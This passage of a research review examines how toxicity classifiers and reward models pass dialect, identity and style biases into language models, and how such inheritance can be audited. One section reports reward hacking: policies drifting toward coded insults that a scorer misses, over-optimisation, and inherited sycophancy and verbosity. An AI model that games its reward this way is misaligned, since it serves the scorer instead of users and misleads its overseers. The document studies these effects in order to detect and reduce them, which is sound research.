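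Reward models based on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher. One developer trained a Gemma version and a Llama version on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom". The same split appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models before they were trained as reward models.

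Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With about 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset, the gap largely disappeared, though a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's reward models showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team had used a training method designed to preserve features of the base model.

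These results cover only one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues did not train policies on the reward models. Still, the results suggest a longer route for inheritance. If a filter changes what a base model learns in pretraining, and developers build a reward model from that base, the filter's effects could reach policies that never saw the filtered data. Nobody has traced a specific filter error along this route. Dialect bias in particular may not carry over this way, because in Yang's AI2 result the bias reversed after instruction tuning, so it was not simply a fixed property of the base model.

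*One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular model families. A policy built on the same base model as its reward model may therefore receive higher scores than its answers deserve.

### Drifting into the blind spot

The errors described so far penalize acceptable text. A scorer can also miss harmful text, and a policy trained on its scores may then produce more such text.

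How much more common the missed insults become depends on what the starting model writes. Suppose a classifier gives open insults a toxicity score of 0.9 but scores coded insults at 0.05, the same as harmless text, and a developer uses the negative of the score as the reward with a *β* of 0.1. On an ordinary prompt, the starting model might write 97% harmless text, 2% open insults and 1% coded ones. Training removes almost all the open insults, and the coded ones stay at about 1%. On a hostile prompt, the model might start with 10% harmless text, 60% open insults and 30% coded ones. After training, 75% of its output is coded insults. In both cases, the classifier scores almost all of the trained model's output as harmless.

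The drift is stronger if the missed text scores better than the acceptable alternative. Ghosh and colleagues found that Perspective scored a sentence with a common Hindi insult 0.64 lower than "You are a Tamilian!" With the same *β*, a policy's odds of producing the insult rather than the other sentence would increase by a factor of about 600.

Researchers call the general problem reward over-optimisation, in which the policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that true quality first rises as the policy moves away from the starting model, then falls. The position of the peak depends on the size of the reward model, the strength of the penalty and the amount of preference data.

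Recent work finds the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) rewarded models for meeting the criteria in a rubric, a checklist for a good answer, and compared that score with a more trusted one. In a medical test, both scores rose until about step 240, when the trusted score peaked at 31.2%. The trusted score had fallen by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds over-optimisation even in methods that have no separate reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case to a reward model that had accidentally learned to score answers highly if they contained apologies.

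An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to a collapse. *Optimizing the Score* notes that the model can also improve steadily or decline immediately, depending on how the scorer's errors relate to the behaviour that training favours.

Developers can detect over-optimisation because quality drops, and they can stop training at the peak. A dialect bias might go undetected, because average quality stays the same if the mainstream answer is as good as the AAE answer it replaces. The shift also begins with the first steps of training.

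### Policies trained on biased scorers

The best evidence that a policy inherits a reward model's bias concerns style. Reward models respond to surface features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that such features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with those of people. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained the same policies twice with GRPO, once on an ordinary reward model and once on a corrected copy, to test whether the policies pick up this bias.

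The reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features. Liu and colleagues found the directions in those features that vary with attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and reduced their influence on the sum. On a test in which style conflicted with people's preferences, the model chose the preferred answer 20% of the time before the correction and 56% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judged the trained policies, so the evaluation did not rely on the reward model's own scores.

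| Policy | Reward model | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 | 4.02 |
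| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 | 4.01 |

For each policy, the two training runs differ only in the reward model, so differences in their results are good evidence of inheritance. The result for verbosity in Qwen is the clearest. The sycophancy scores are all low, and their changes could partly be noise.

Demir and colleagues come closest to a direct test for social groups. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. Their reward model, from the Skywork series, scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a shift that was equal for every answer would cancel. But the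 shift was larger for answers that the policy had written for those prompts, so it also changed the answers' scores relative to one another, and GRPO doesn't remove those differences.

Demir and colleagues reduced the gap by adding a term to the reward. In one version, they took the policy's answers to both prompts, swapped words such as "she" and "he" where necessary, scored all the answers under the same prompt, and rewarded a smaller difference between the two average scores. Answer quality held up. The experiment makes it plausible that the policy inherits the reward model's bias, but it doesn't compare the policy with one trained on an unbiased reward model. Ordinary training might also widen a gap because a policy improves faster on prompts it already handles well.

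Choi and colleagues trained reward models under constraints that limit differences between demographic groups. They proved that, under the penalised objective, a fairer reward leads to a fairer policy, and they report less demographic bias in the resulting language models. This is consistent with language models inheriting bias from the reward model.

Only one study seems to have trained a policy on a reward model with a known dialect bias and then measured anything about dialect. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on the scores of Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, one of the few models that scored mainstream English higher in both of Mire and colleagues' comparisons. They then prompted the policy with text in AAE and in mainstream English and compared the probabilities it gave to personality traits and occupations as descriptions of the speaker.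 These associations hardly changed after training, either with this method or with two others that used no separate reward model.

This is weak evidence against inheritance. The test measures prejudice about speakers, while the reward model's known bias concerns the wording of answers. Barnhart and colleagues trained on general conversations about helpfulness and harm, in which Llama presumably wrote few answers in AAE, so the bias had few chances to affect training. They also made only one pass through the data and trained only a small set of added weights.

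In 2022, Faal and colleagues already had the two classifiers needed for a better test. They trained one toxicity classifier in the ordinary way and another that also learned to recognise mentions of gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, to reduce false positives on such mentions. Rewarding GPT-2 with the second classifier cut its chance of a toxic continuation after harmless prompts from 23% to 0.5%, as scored by Perspective. The perplexity of its text rose from 71 to 95 on religious prompts but changed by less than 10% on prompts about gender and ethnic groups. The rise could come from the classifier's bias about religion, but we can't tell, because Faal and colleagues compared the two classifiers only on how well they classified text and never trained a language model with the ordinary one as the reward.

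The missing experiment for dialect would follow the design of Liu and colleagues by training two identical policies, one on a reward model that scores AAE answers lower and the other on a copy without that bias. RM-Mistral-7B would be a natural choice because it had the largest bias of the 17 models on machine-translated AAE but almost none on human-written AAE. Training on it would show which of these measurements predicts what a policy learns.

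## Does the inherited judgment last when norms change or training continues?

A developer can quickly replace an outdated classifier, but that doesn't change the labels already stored in the corpus or the weights of a model trained on them. Relabeling the corpus doesn't change the trained model either, so how long an inherited judgment lasts depends on all three. Classifiers do go out of date, and some effects of pretraining survive later training. But nobody seems to have traced an outdated norm from a classifier's labels into a language model, so the evidence for a lasting effect comes from separate studies of each step.

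### A standard from 2017

Korbak and colleagues published their pretraining experiments in 2023, but the standard of toxicity they used is older. They labelled their text with the "unbiased" version of Detoxify, which dates from 2020 and was trained on people's ratings of comments from the Civil Comments platform. The comments end in 2017, when the platform closed, though the ratings may be as recent as 2019, the year the dataset dates from. The 2026 toolkit CuratorKIT still uses Detoxify.

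Most insults from 2017 are still insults, so age alone doesn't make the labels wrong. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) distinguish two kinds of change that can make them wrong. If *x* is a comment and *y* the verdict on it, *P*(*x*) changes when people write about new subjects or use new words. *P*(*y* | *x*) changes when moderators judge the same comment differently, for example because a newspaper has tightened its rules, and only this second kind of change can be a change of norms.

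The correct label for a text can also change when a word gains a new meaning, even if norms stay the same. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) compiles 19 English words that have both a harmless and a derogatory sense, using newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. "Snowflake" and "ratchet", for example, have become insults but still refer to weather and tools. A classifier trained before such a shift would miss the insult, and conditional training would then present it to the model as good text. An old classifier makes the opposite error with reclaimed slurs, which it keeps flagging.

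### How quickly classifiers age

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, trained and tested classifiers on five collections of social media posts, splitting each collection in two ways. One split was random across the whole period. The other used the earliest 70% of posts for training and the latest 15% for testing. The gap between the two results shows how much worse a classifier does on posts newer than its training data. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

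| Collection | Period covered | F1, random split | F1, later posts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, racism and sexism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian tweets, hatred of immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| English tweets, abuse and hate speech | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |
| Chinese Weibo posts, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |

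A general chatbot that had not trained on the earlier English tweets scored 7 points higher on the later ones than on the random sample, so the later tweets were not simply harder to classify. The Chinese result shows that elapsed time is a poor guide to how outdated a classifier has become. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Chinese collection changed less because it covers only sexism, and that differences in language or in how the posts were collected may also have contributed.

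The decline can be fast. Justen and colleagues divided comments from a large German newspaper, dated November 2018 to June 2020, into four-month blocks, then trained a classifier on each block and tested it on the others. F1 (on a scale of 0 to 1) fell by up to 0.31 on later comments, most sharply after the COVID-19 pandemic brought in words such as "lockdown". These classifiers relied on counts of the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, so new vocabulary probably hurt them more than it would hurt Detoxify, which builds on a pretrained language model.

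Both studies seem to have measured changes in subject and vocabulary more than changes in norms. A single annotation project labeled each of Jin's collections, so the oldest and newest posts were presumably judged by much the same standard. The German data could have revealed a change in norms, because professional moderators judged each comment before publication. But classifiers trained on later comments did about as well on earlier ones. If the moderators had changed their standards, errors should have appeared in both directions.

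*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer decline. The study tested 20 models, including Perspective, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to changes in language and in what people find offensive, including reclaimed slurs, but they did not try to separate the causes.

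Their figures suggest a simpler explanation. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts every year, so it apparently called everything harmless. Such a model has an F1 on harmless posts of

2*p* / (1 + *p*),

where *p* is the share of posts that are harmless. Its score rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022, which means that *p* rose from about 50% to about 71%. As hateful posts become rarer, false positives make up more of what a classifier flags, and its F1 on hateful posts falls even if it is as good as before. Given *p* and a model's two F1 scores, one can calculate what share of hateful posts it caught and what share of harmless posts it flagged.

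| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 → 2022 | Hateful posts caught (estimate) | Harmless posts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.49 → 0.44 | 35% → 34% | 8% → 8% |
| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 49% → 49% | 44% → 44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.60 | 81% → 81% | 31% → 36% |

By this estimate, Perspective and mT0-large did as well on posts from 2022 as on posts from 2017, and GPT-4o did only slightly worse. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also note that the models' training data reached 2021 or later, so the test mostly ran newer systems on older posts. It therefore provides little evidence of how a classifier's performance changes in the years after its training. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a word with a recent coinage in 341 sentences, and Perspective's classification changed for only 2.9% of them.

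There is good evidence that a classifier can do badly on subjects and words it has not seen, but no comparable measurement of outdated norms. Researchers could test this directly by having people judge the same texts again several years later.

### Old labels from a changing classifier

Unlike Detoxify, Perspective kept changing, while its old scores remained in use. *RealToxicityPrompts* contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, split into prompts and continuations, which its makers scored with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored them in February 2023. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from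 non-toxic to toxic.

The examples with the largest changes suggest that Jigsaw had mostly corrected mistakes rather than adopted a more tolerant standard. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Many of the prompts whose scores rose contained swear words inside longer words, which the old version had apparently missed.

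The way the sentences were chosen also contributed to the fall. *RealToxicityPrompts* took equal numbers from each quarter of the toxicity scale, so half of the sentences had scored 0.5 or more, a far higher share than on the web. Such a selection collects many of the old version's false positives, which any new version with different errors would score lower on average. The result therefore shows that the old version's labels were unstable, but not that Perspective had become more lenient in general. The 2023 version might well have kept much of the text that a developer would have filtered out with Perspective in 2020.

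The updates also changed comparisons between language models. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark that had been running for only about six months. Thirteen models received new scores, causing 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. A developer who used such a ranking to choose a model or a detoxification method might have chosen differently a few months later.

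Users could not avoid the problem by staying with one version. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users select a version and without publishing a list of changes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will remain active until 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check an old label by rerunning the classifier, unless Jigsaw releases the models.

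To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Their archive will help researchers compare new classifiers with Perspective. But its scores date from near the end of the service, so it can't recover the scores that an earlier version gave to a pretraining corpus. The labels in such a corpus may still exist when there is no longer any way to reproduce them.

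### The value-lock argument

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, use the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology based on language models will entrench older, less inclusive views. Social movements change how people talk about a subject, often deliberately, but a model learns from text collected at one time. The researchers thought that retraining large models from scratch would cost too much to keep up with such changes. They also argued that filtering can remove text that records a change, such as writing in which people reclaim a slur.

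As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and also wrote and revised articles about earlier shootings. A model trained before these edits would have missed the recent events and learned an older account of the past. Movements that receive little media attention may leave too little text for even a new model to learn from.

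The cost of retraining now looks like the weaker part of the argument, since developers regularly train new models. But reusing a filter can still carry an old judgment into a new model. The filters OpenAI reused from GPT-4o for gpt-oss dealt with subjects such as biosecurity, where norms have probably changed less than they have for slang. A reused toxicity filter would select recent text for the new model by an old standard.

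Later work has developed the worry but has not measured it. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which studies whether language models can reproduce ordinary people's judgments of what is reasonable, warns of a "democratic lag", in which models reflect past majorities. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates people and AI assistants whose values change together. In the simulation, strong alignment to static values slows people's adaptation to a changing environment and can lock them into outdated values. This shows that lock-in is possible under the simulation's assumptions, but not that it is happening.

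Some evidence suggests that language models in general reflect fairly recent values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares models with three successive waves of the World Values Survey. In the five countries whose values the models matched well, the match was closest with the latest wave. Franzese and colleagues had to allow for a bias towards the present when they used language models to build their word list. Models tend to treat a word that is offensive only today as if it had always been offensive, so the researchers showed the model each word's definitions but not the word.

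These findings make it unlikely that models generally reflect outdated norms, but they don't show whether a filter's outdated judgments persist. A model could express current views on divorce or religion and still avoid a slang word because an old classifier had marked it as toxic. To detect that, researchers would need to train two models on the same text, one with labels from an old classifier and one with labels from a current one, and compare how they use words whose acceptability has changed, which no study seems to have done.

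### Labels at the start or near the end of training

Korbak and colleagues tested whether it matters when a model starts training on a classifier's labels. They trained models in the ordinary way on 50% or 90% of the 3.32 billion tokens, then used the labels for only the last 1.6 billion or 330 million. Models trained with the labels throughout were considerably less toxic than both of these groups.

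The paper gives exact scores only for a parallel experiment on personal information, such as email addresses, in which a different detector supplied the labels. The average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels on only the last 1.6 billion tokens, and 0.0023 with labels on only the last 330 million. Another model then searched for prompts that would make the trained models reveal personal information. It needed ten rounds to raise the score of the model with labels throughout to the level that a late-labelled model had reached after one round.

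The late labels covered a tenth or half of all the training, but they evidently did not erase all the habits from ordinary pretraining. Fine-tuning often uses less than 2% as much data as pretraining, so something a model learned from a classifier early on might also resist a later correction. This is only an analogy, because the experiment added labels late and did not test whether the effect of early ones could be undone. The models with labels throughout were also trained on twice or ten times as much labelled text as the others, so quantity may matter more than timing.

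Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, come closer to testing persistence. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewrites, refusals and tags of Maini and colleagues at the start, after 20% or after 60% of training. Until then, the models saw only text rated safe. Another model saw only such text throughout.

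The researchers measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after pretraining, after instruction tuning (which teaches a model to follow requests and here included safety training), and after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems. The timing of the methods in pretraining still affected compliance after both later stages.

The best time to start the methods depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary generation, models in which the methods began after 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining and after instruction tuning, and the model that began after 20% was the safest after the mathematics training. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining, which fits Maini and colleagues' results. With the search method that uses the tags, starting at the beginning worked best at all three stages.

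The models' internal features also retained the distinction that the tags taught after developers stopped supplying the tags. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish safe from unsafe text using only these features. It worked best on models trained with the tags from the start, including after instruction tuning.

This is the best evidence so far that the effects of labels in pretraining can survive ordinary further training. But it concerns the avoidance of harmful content, which the instruction tuning reinforced, rather than a mistake that later training tried to remove. Starting sooner also gave a model more of the safety data, but Sam and colleagues point out that more of this data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters as well. The study doesn't test whether a model would keep an outdated aversion to a word after training on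 newer text that uses it harmlessly.

### What later training can undo

In the strongest example of a reversal, OpenAI largely undid DALL·E 2's skew towards male executives by fine-tuning it on reweighted data. Enough preference data also largely closed the gap between Llama and Gemma in one of Christian and colleagues' experiments on reward models. These cases show that enough relevant data can later change a tendency learned in pretraining.

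The effort needed also depends on how the developers used the labels. With conditional training, part of the correction may require no training at all. In the earlier worked example, the dialect made up 1.68% of the "good" sentences and 5.68% of the "bad" ones, which were 91.9% and 8.1% of the corpus. If the developers let the model choose between the two tokens in the same proportions as in the corpus, the dialect's share of its output becomes

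0.919 × 1.68% + 0.081 × 5.68% ≈ 2%,

the same as in the original corpus. The real insults would come back as well, so the developers would still need better labels or further training to restore the dialect alone. But the model has already learned the dialect.

Filtering leaves more to repair, because a developer would have to replace the text the filter removed. This may be easy for a single word whose meaning has changed, since a modest number of recent examples could show its current use. It would be harder for a dialect that was already rare in the corpus before filtering. If a filter removes a harmless word from every new corpus, successive models could also fail to learn it, although any of them could still be taught it.

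A preference learned through reinforcement learning can be hard to reverse by the same method. Suppose a biased reward has reduced the share of answers in AAE to about 0.5%, as in an earlier example, and the developers then correct the reward model and continue training with groups of eight answers per prompt. Only about 4% of the groups would contain an answer in AAE, so the training could rarely compare one with other answers. Even when it could, an unbiased reward would not change the odds between equally good answers. Fine-tuning on examples in AAE would be a more direct correction, because the model would not have to produce the examples itself.

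Ordinary further training may therefore leave an inherited judgment in place, even though suitable new text could change it. Instruction tuning on polite requests in mainstream English, for example, does little to change what a model learned about a reclaimed slur. Inherited judgments seem to persist by default, but this is an inference from studies of safety behaviour and personal information, because nobody has measured how long an outdated norm lasts in a model.

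## How can the inheritance be audited?

Developers usually check whether a filter worked by scoring the trained model's output with a toxicity classifier. If the same classifier labelled the training data, this check can't detect inheritance, because the classifier repeats in its scoring any mistakes the model learned from it. A better audit tests the classifier, the labels and the model separately, each time using a judge other than that classifier.

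### Why the usual check fails

Circular evaluation means grading a model with the classifier that labelled its training data. Hartmann and colleagues describe how this became routine with Perspective. Researchers labelled datasets with Perspective's scores, trained new classifiers and text generators on those labels, and graded these models with Perspective or benchmarks it had labelled. A model with Perspective's biases does well on such tests "because the errors are in the standard itself".

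The earlier worked example shows how much this check can miss. The classifier flagged 81,040 of the million sentences and let 10,000 toxic ones through. Suppose a model trained on the remaining sentences wrote text exactly like them. The same classifier would flag nothing, so the measured toxicity would be zero, but about 1.1% of the model's sentences would be toxic and the dialect's share would have fallen from 2% to 1.68%.

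Korbak and colleagues graded their models in this circular way. They also used Detoxify's scores to help choose the training settings, including the threshold. A second measure, which did not depend on Detoxify, compared each model's probabilities with GPT-3's on 4,096 texts that GPT-3 had written. This can reveal a general decline in ability but could miss one limited to AAE, because if one GPT-3 text in a thousand was in AAE, the sample contained only about four.

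Welbl and colleagues partly avoided using Perspective as both filter and grader. They filtered a model's output with a separate classifier built on the language model BERT. But they filtered the training data with Perspective because it best matched their automatic evaluation.

Human ratings suggest that filtering the training data with Perspective made its scores less reliable. The correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings was 0.49 for output from the model trained on unfiltered data and 0.30 for output from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. For the BERT classifier, which had not filtered the training data, the correlation fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. But the classifier used for filtering did not always become less reliable. When BERT filtered the output of the model trained on unfiltered data, its correlation with the ratings rose slightly, to 0.62,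 while Perspective's fell to 0.35.

### Testing the classifier

An audit can start with texts whose correct label is clear, such as harmless sentences that mention an identity, or pairs of sentences that say the same thing in two dialects. Developers can do this with little effort before they train a language model.

Functional test suites group such texts by the ability each one tests. *HateCheck* contains 3,728 short texts in 29 tests, which are based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate. The suite requires only a classifier's verdicts, so it also works on closed commercial systems.

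Separate tests can reveal problems that an overall score hides. Perspective was right on 76.6% of all the texts but on only 3.8% of negated hateful statements, such as one saying that no member of some group deserves to die. The suite also has to include hateful texts. SiftNinja, another commercial classifier, got 86.6% of the harmless texts right mainly because it flagged so little, and it caught only 9.0% of the hateful ones.

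An auditor should use the same score and threshold as the filter. *HateCheck* used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5, so its results don't show how many of the same texts would be removed by a filter using the general toxicity score and a threshold of 0.05.

*HateCheck* points out that passing a test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness. It leaves out humour and other cases on which people disagree, has no tests for dialect, and uses a fixed list that can't keep up with changes in language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. Auditors would have to write the missing tests themselves, preferably with people who speak the variety being tested. Machine translation is a poor substitute, because Mire and colleagues got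 conflicting results for machine-translated and human-written AAE.

The number of texts an auditor needs depends on the size of the difference. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the classifier's false-positive rates for two groups and *p̄* is their average, the number of harmless texts per group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

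The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test shows a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For the rates in the worked example, 20% and 4%, about 64 texts per group are enough. To distinguish 6% from 4%, an auditor needs about 1,860 per group.

The formula assumes that the texts are independent, but texts written from the same template are not. *HateCheck* has 81 texts with reclaimed slurs, but they use only five different words. Perspective got every text wrong for three of these words and 73% right for another, so an auditor learns less from the 81 texts than from 81 unrelated sentences.

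This step can show that a dialect or an identity term changes the label the classifier assigns, but not how often such text occurs in the corpus or whether a language model learns the error.

### Asking speakers to check the labels

Next, people who speak the affected variety judge a sample of text from the corpus without seeing the classifier's labels. The sample should include both flagged and unflagged text, because flagged text alone isn't enough to estimate the false-positive rate or how much toxic text the classifier missed.

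The auditor also has to weight the results by how many sentences the classifier flagged and how many it kept. In the worked example, it flagged 4,600 dialect sentences and kept 15,400. Suppose speakers read 200 of each and find 165 of the flagged ones and 197 of the kept ones harmless. Pooling the two samples would give the classifier a false-positive rate of 165 out of 362, or 46%. Scaled up to the corpus, there are about 3,800 harmless sentences among the flagged ones and 15,200 among the kept ones, so the true rate is about 20%.

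What an auditor asks the speakers also matters. Welbl and colleagues found that their raters did not know how to judge reclaimed slurs when the author's identity was unknown or the author was a language model. The researchers thought models generally shouldn't use such words, because a model has no identity. An auditor could therefore ask separately whether a text is acceptable from the person who wrote it and whether it would be acceptable from a chatbot. If it is acceptable only from the person, a developer may want the model to understand the text but not to write like it. Deleting the text would then be a mistake, but marking it with a control token might be reasonable.

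Speakers will often disagree. *HateCheck*'s annotators were almost unanimous (kappa 0.93) because its developers had written clear cases. The developers then discarded 173 texts to remove the few unclear ones. Agreement was lower among Welbl and colleagues' raters, who judged text written by models (0.48 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha). Agreement in an audit of web text will probably be closer to that of Welbl and colleagues' raters. Hartmann and colleagues recommend reporting disagreements between groups of annotators instead of averaging them away.

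The work can also be unpleasant. In Welbl and colleagues' survey, about 62% of annotators said at least once that it had affected their well-being more negatively than similar tasks without toxic text. This is a reason to be careful about asking people to read thousands of examples to detect a small difference.

If the auditor has access to the corpus, this step gives the best evidence about the labels, but it doesn't show what a model learns from them.

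### Training matched models

An auditor can test for inheritance itself by training several small models that differ only in how their training text was selected. The table shows this design for the worked example.

| Training text | Sentences | In the dialect | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 2.00% | 5.0% |
| Filtered with the classifier's labels | 918,960 | 1.68% | 1.1% |
| Same number of sentences removed at random | 918,960 | 2.00% | 5.0% |
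| Filtered with corrected labels, then cut at random to the same size | 918,960 | 2.00% | 1.0% |

If the model trained on the classifier's selection handles the dialect worse than the one trained on a random selection, the smaller corpus can't be the reason. But the difference could still come from the correct removal of insults. Comparing the model trained on the classifier's selection with one trained on the corrected selection isolates the effect of the classifier's mistakes. Welbl and colleagues reported neither control, so their dialect result is hard to interpret. For conditional training, the equivalent of random removal is to assign the "bad" token to the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

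The models should have the same design and train on the same number of tokens. An auditor should also repeat each run with different random starting values, because two models trained on identical text still differ a little. Correcting the labels is the hardest part, because people can't check a whole corpus. The auditor would have to train a new classifier on the speakers' verdicts, and that classifier will make its own mistakes.

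Such an experiment can show that the classifier's mistakes changed the small models, but it is weaker evidence about large ones. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, so the effect may be smaller in large models. Running the comparison at two or three sizes would show whether it shrinks as models grow. Later training could also change the result, so the auditor should give all the models the same fine-tuning and test them again.

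Data attribution is a cheaper but less direct method. It estimates how individual texts affect a trained model's behaviour without retraining the model. In one standard form, giving a text *z* slightly more weight in training changes the loss on a test text *x* in proportion to

−∇*L*(*x*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*).

The two ∇*L* terms are the gradients for the two texts, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative result means training on *z* should help the model predict *x*. An auditor could use the formula to estimate which of the removed texts would have most helped the model predict harmless sentences in the dialect.

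The estimate is reliable only for small changes, but a filter may remove billions of texts. Researchers also have to approximate *H* because it is so large for a language model. The method doesn't show whether removing a text was a mistake. It is probably most useful for deciding which removed texts to restore in a matched training run.

### Comparing the models group by group

The finished models need a judge independent of the classifier. Using a different product is not always enough. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it would be a poor judge of a model filtered with Perspective. Even the BERT classifier that Welbl and colleagues used to avoid circularity was trained on Civil Comments. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers with their results reported. If a language model is the judge, they want researchers to publish its settings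 and prompt.

Comparisons based on human ratings need large samples when toxicity rates are low. In Welbl and colleagues' dialect test, the filtered model's average ratings were 0.02 and 0.04. If these were simple shares of toxic outputs, it would take about 1,140 outputs per dialect to detect the difference.

The loss gap on harmless text is much cheaper to measure, but a model can be strongly biased even when the gap is small. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that act on a model's output. Suppose a system generates a text, accepts or rejects it, and tries again after each rejection. Let *c*(*x*) be the probability that it accepts a text *x*, and let *ε* be the lowest such probability for any text. The system then produces *x* with probability

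*p*<sub>filtered</sub>(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · *c*(*x*) / *Z*,

where *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability and *Z* is the average acceptance rate. Since *Z* is at most 1 and *c*(*x*) is at least *ε*, the new probability is at least *ε* · *p*(*x*). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, *n*, gives

increase in loss per token ≤ −(1/*n*) ln *ε*.

With *ε* = 0.25 and *n* = 100, the loss can rise by at most 0.014. Suppose a classifier objects to every text about an actress, and the system accepts only a quarter of those texts but all others. Texts about actresses would become a quarter as common relative to other texts, but an auditor who looked only at the loss would hardly notice, because rejection lowers a text's probability only once and the loss averages that effect over all the text's tokens.

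The proof doesn't cover filtered training data, but Welbl and colleagues argue that the same caution applies. If a model matched its corpus perfectly, filtering its output and training a new model on the result would be equivalent to filtering the corpus. In the worked example, the dialect's share falls from 2% to 1.68%, which would add only about 0.009 per token to such a model's loss on a 20-token dialect sentence. The increase can be larger in practice, because a real model also has fewer examples to learn from. If a filter removes every text of some kind, *ε* is zero and the formula sets no limit.

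A large loss gap on harmless text is therefore a warning sign, but a small gap is only weak evidence that there is no problem. An auditor should also count how often each model writes in the dialect. Distinguishing a rate of 1.68% from one of 2% takes about 28,000 texts per model, by the earlier formula. These texts are easy to generate, but the dialect is hard to recognise, as the errors of Deas and colleagues' detector showed.

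### Recording the classifier

Nobody can repeat an audit without knowing which version of the classifier produced the labels, when, and what threshold the developer used. Keeping the original scores also helps, because they show what a different threshold would have removed. Others can use this record to check the labels, though it can't by itself show that they were right.

For Perspective, the scoring date is often the best substitute for a version number. Developers who used Perspective can still rescore a sample of their corpus before the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues' archive of scores identifies the texts but doesn't include them, so some may no longer be online when later researchers look for them.

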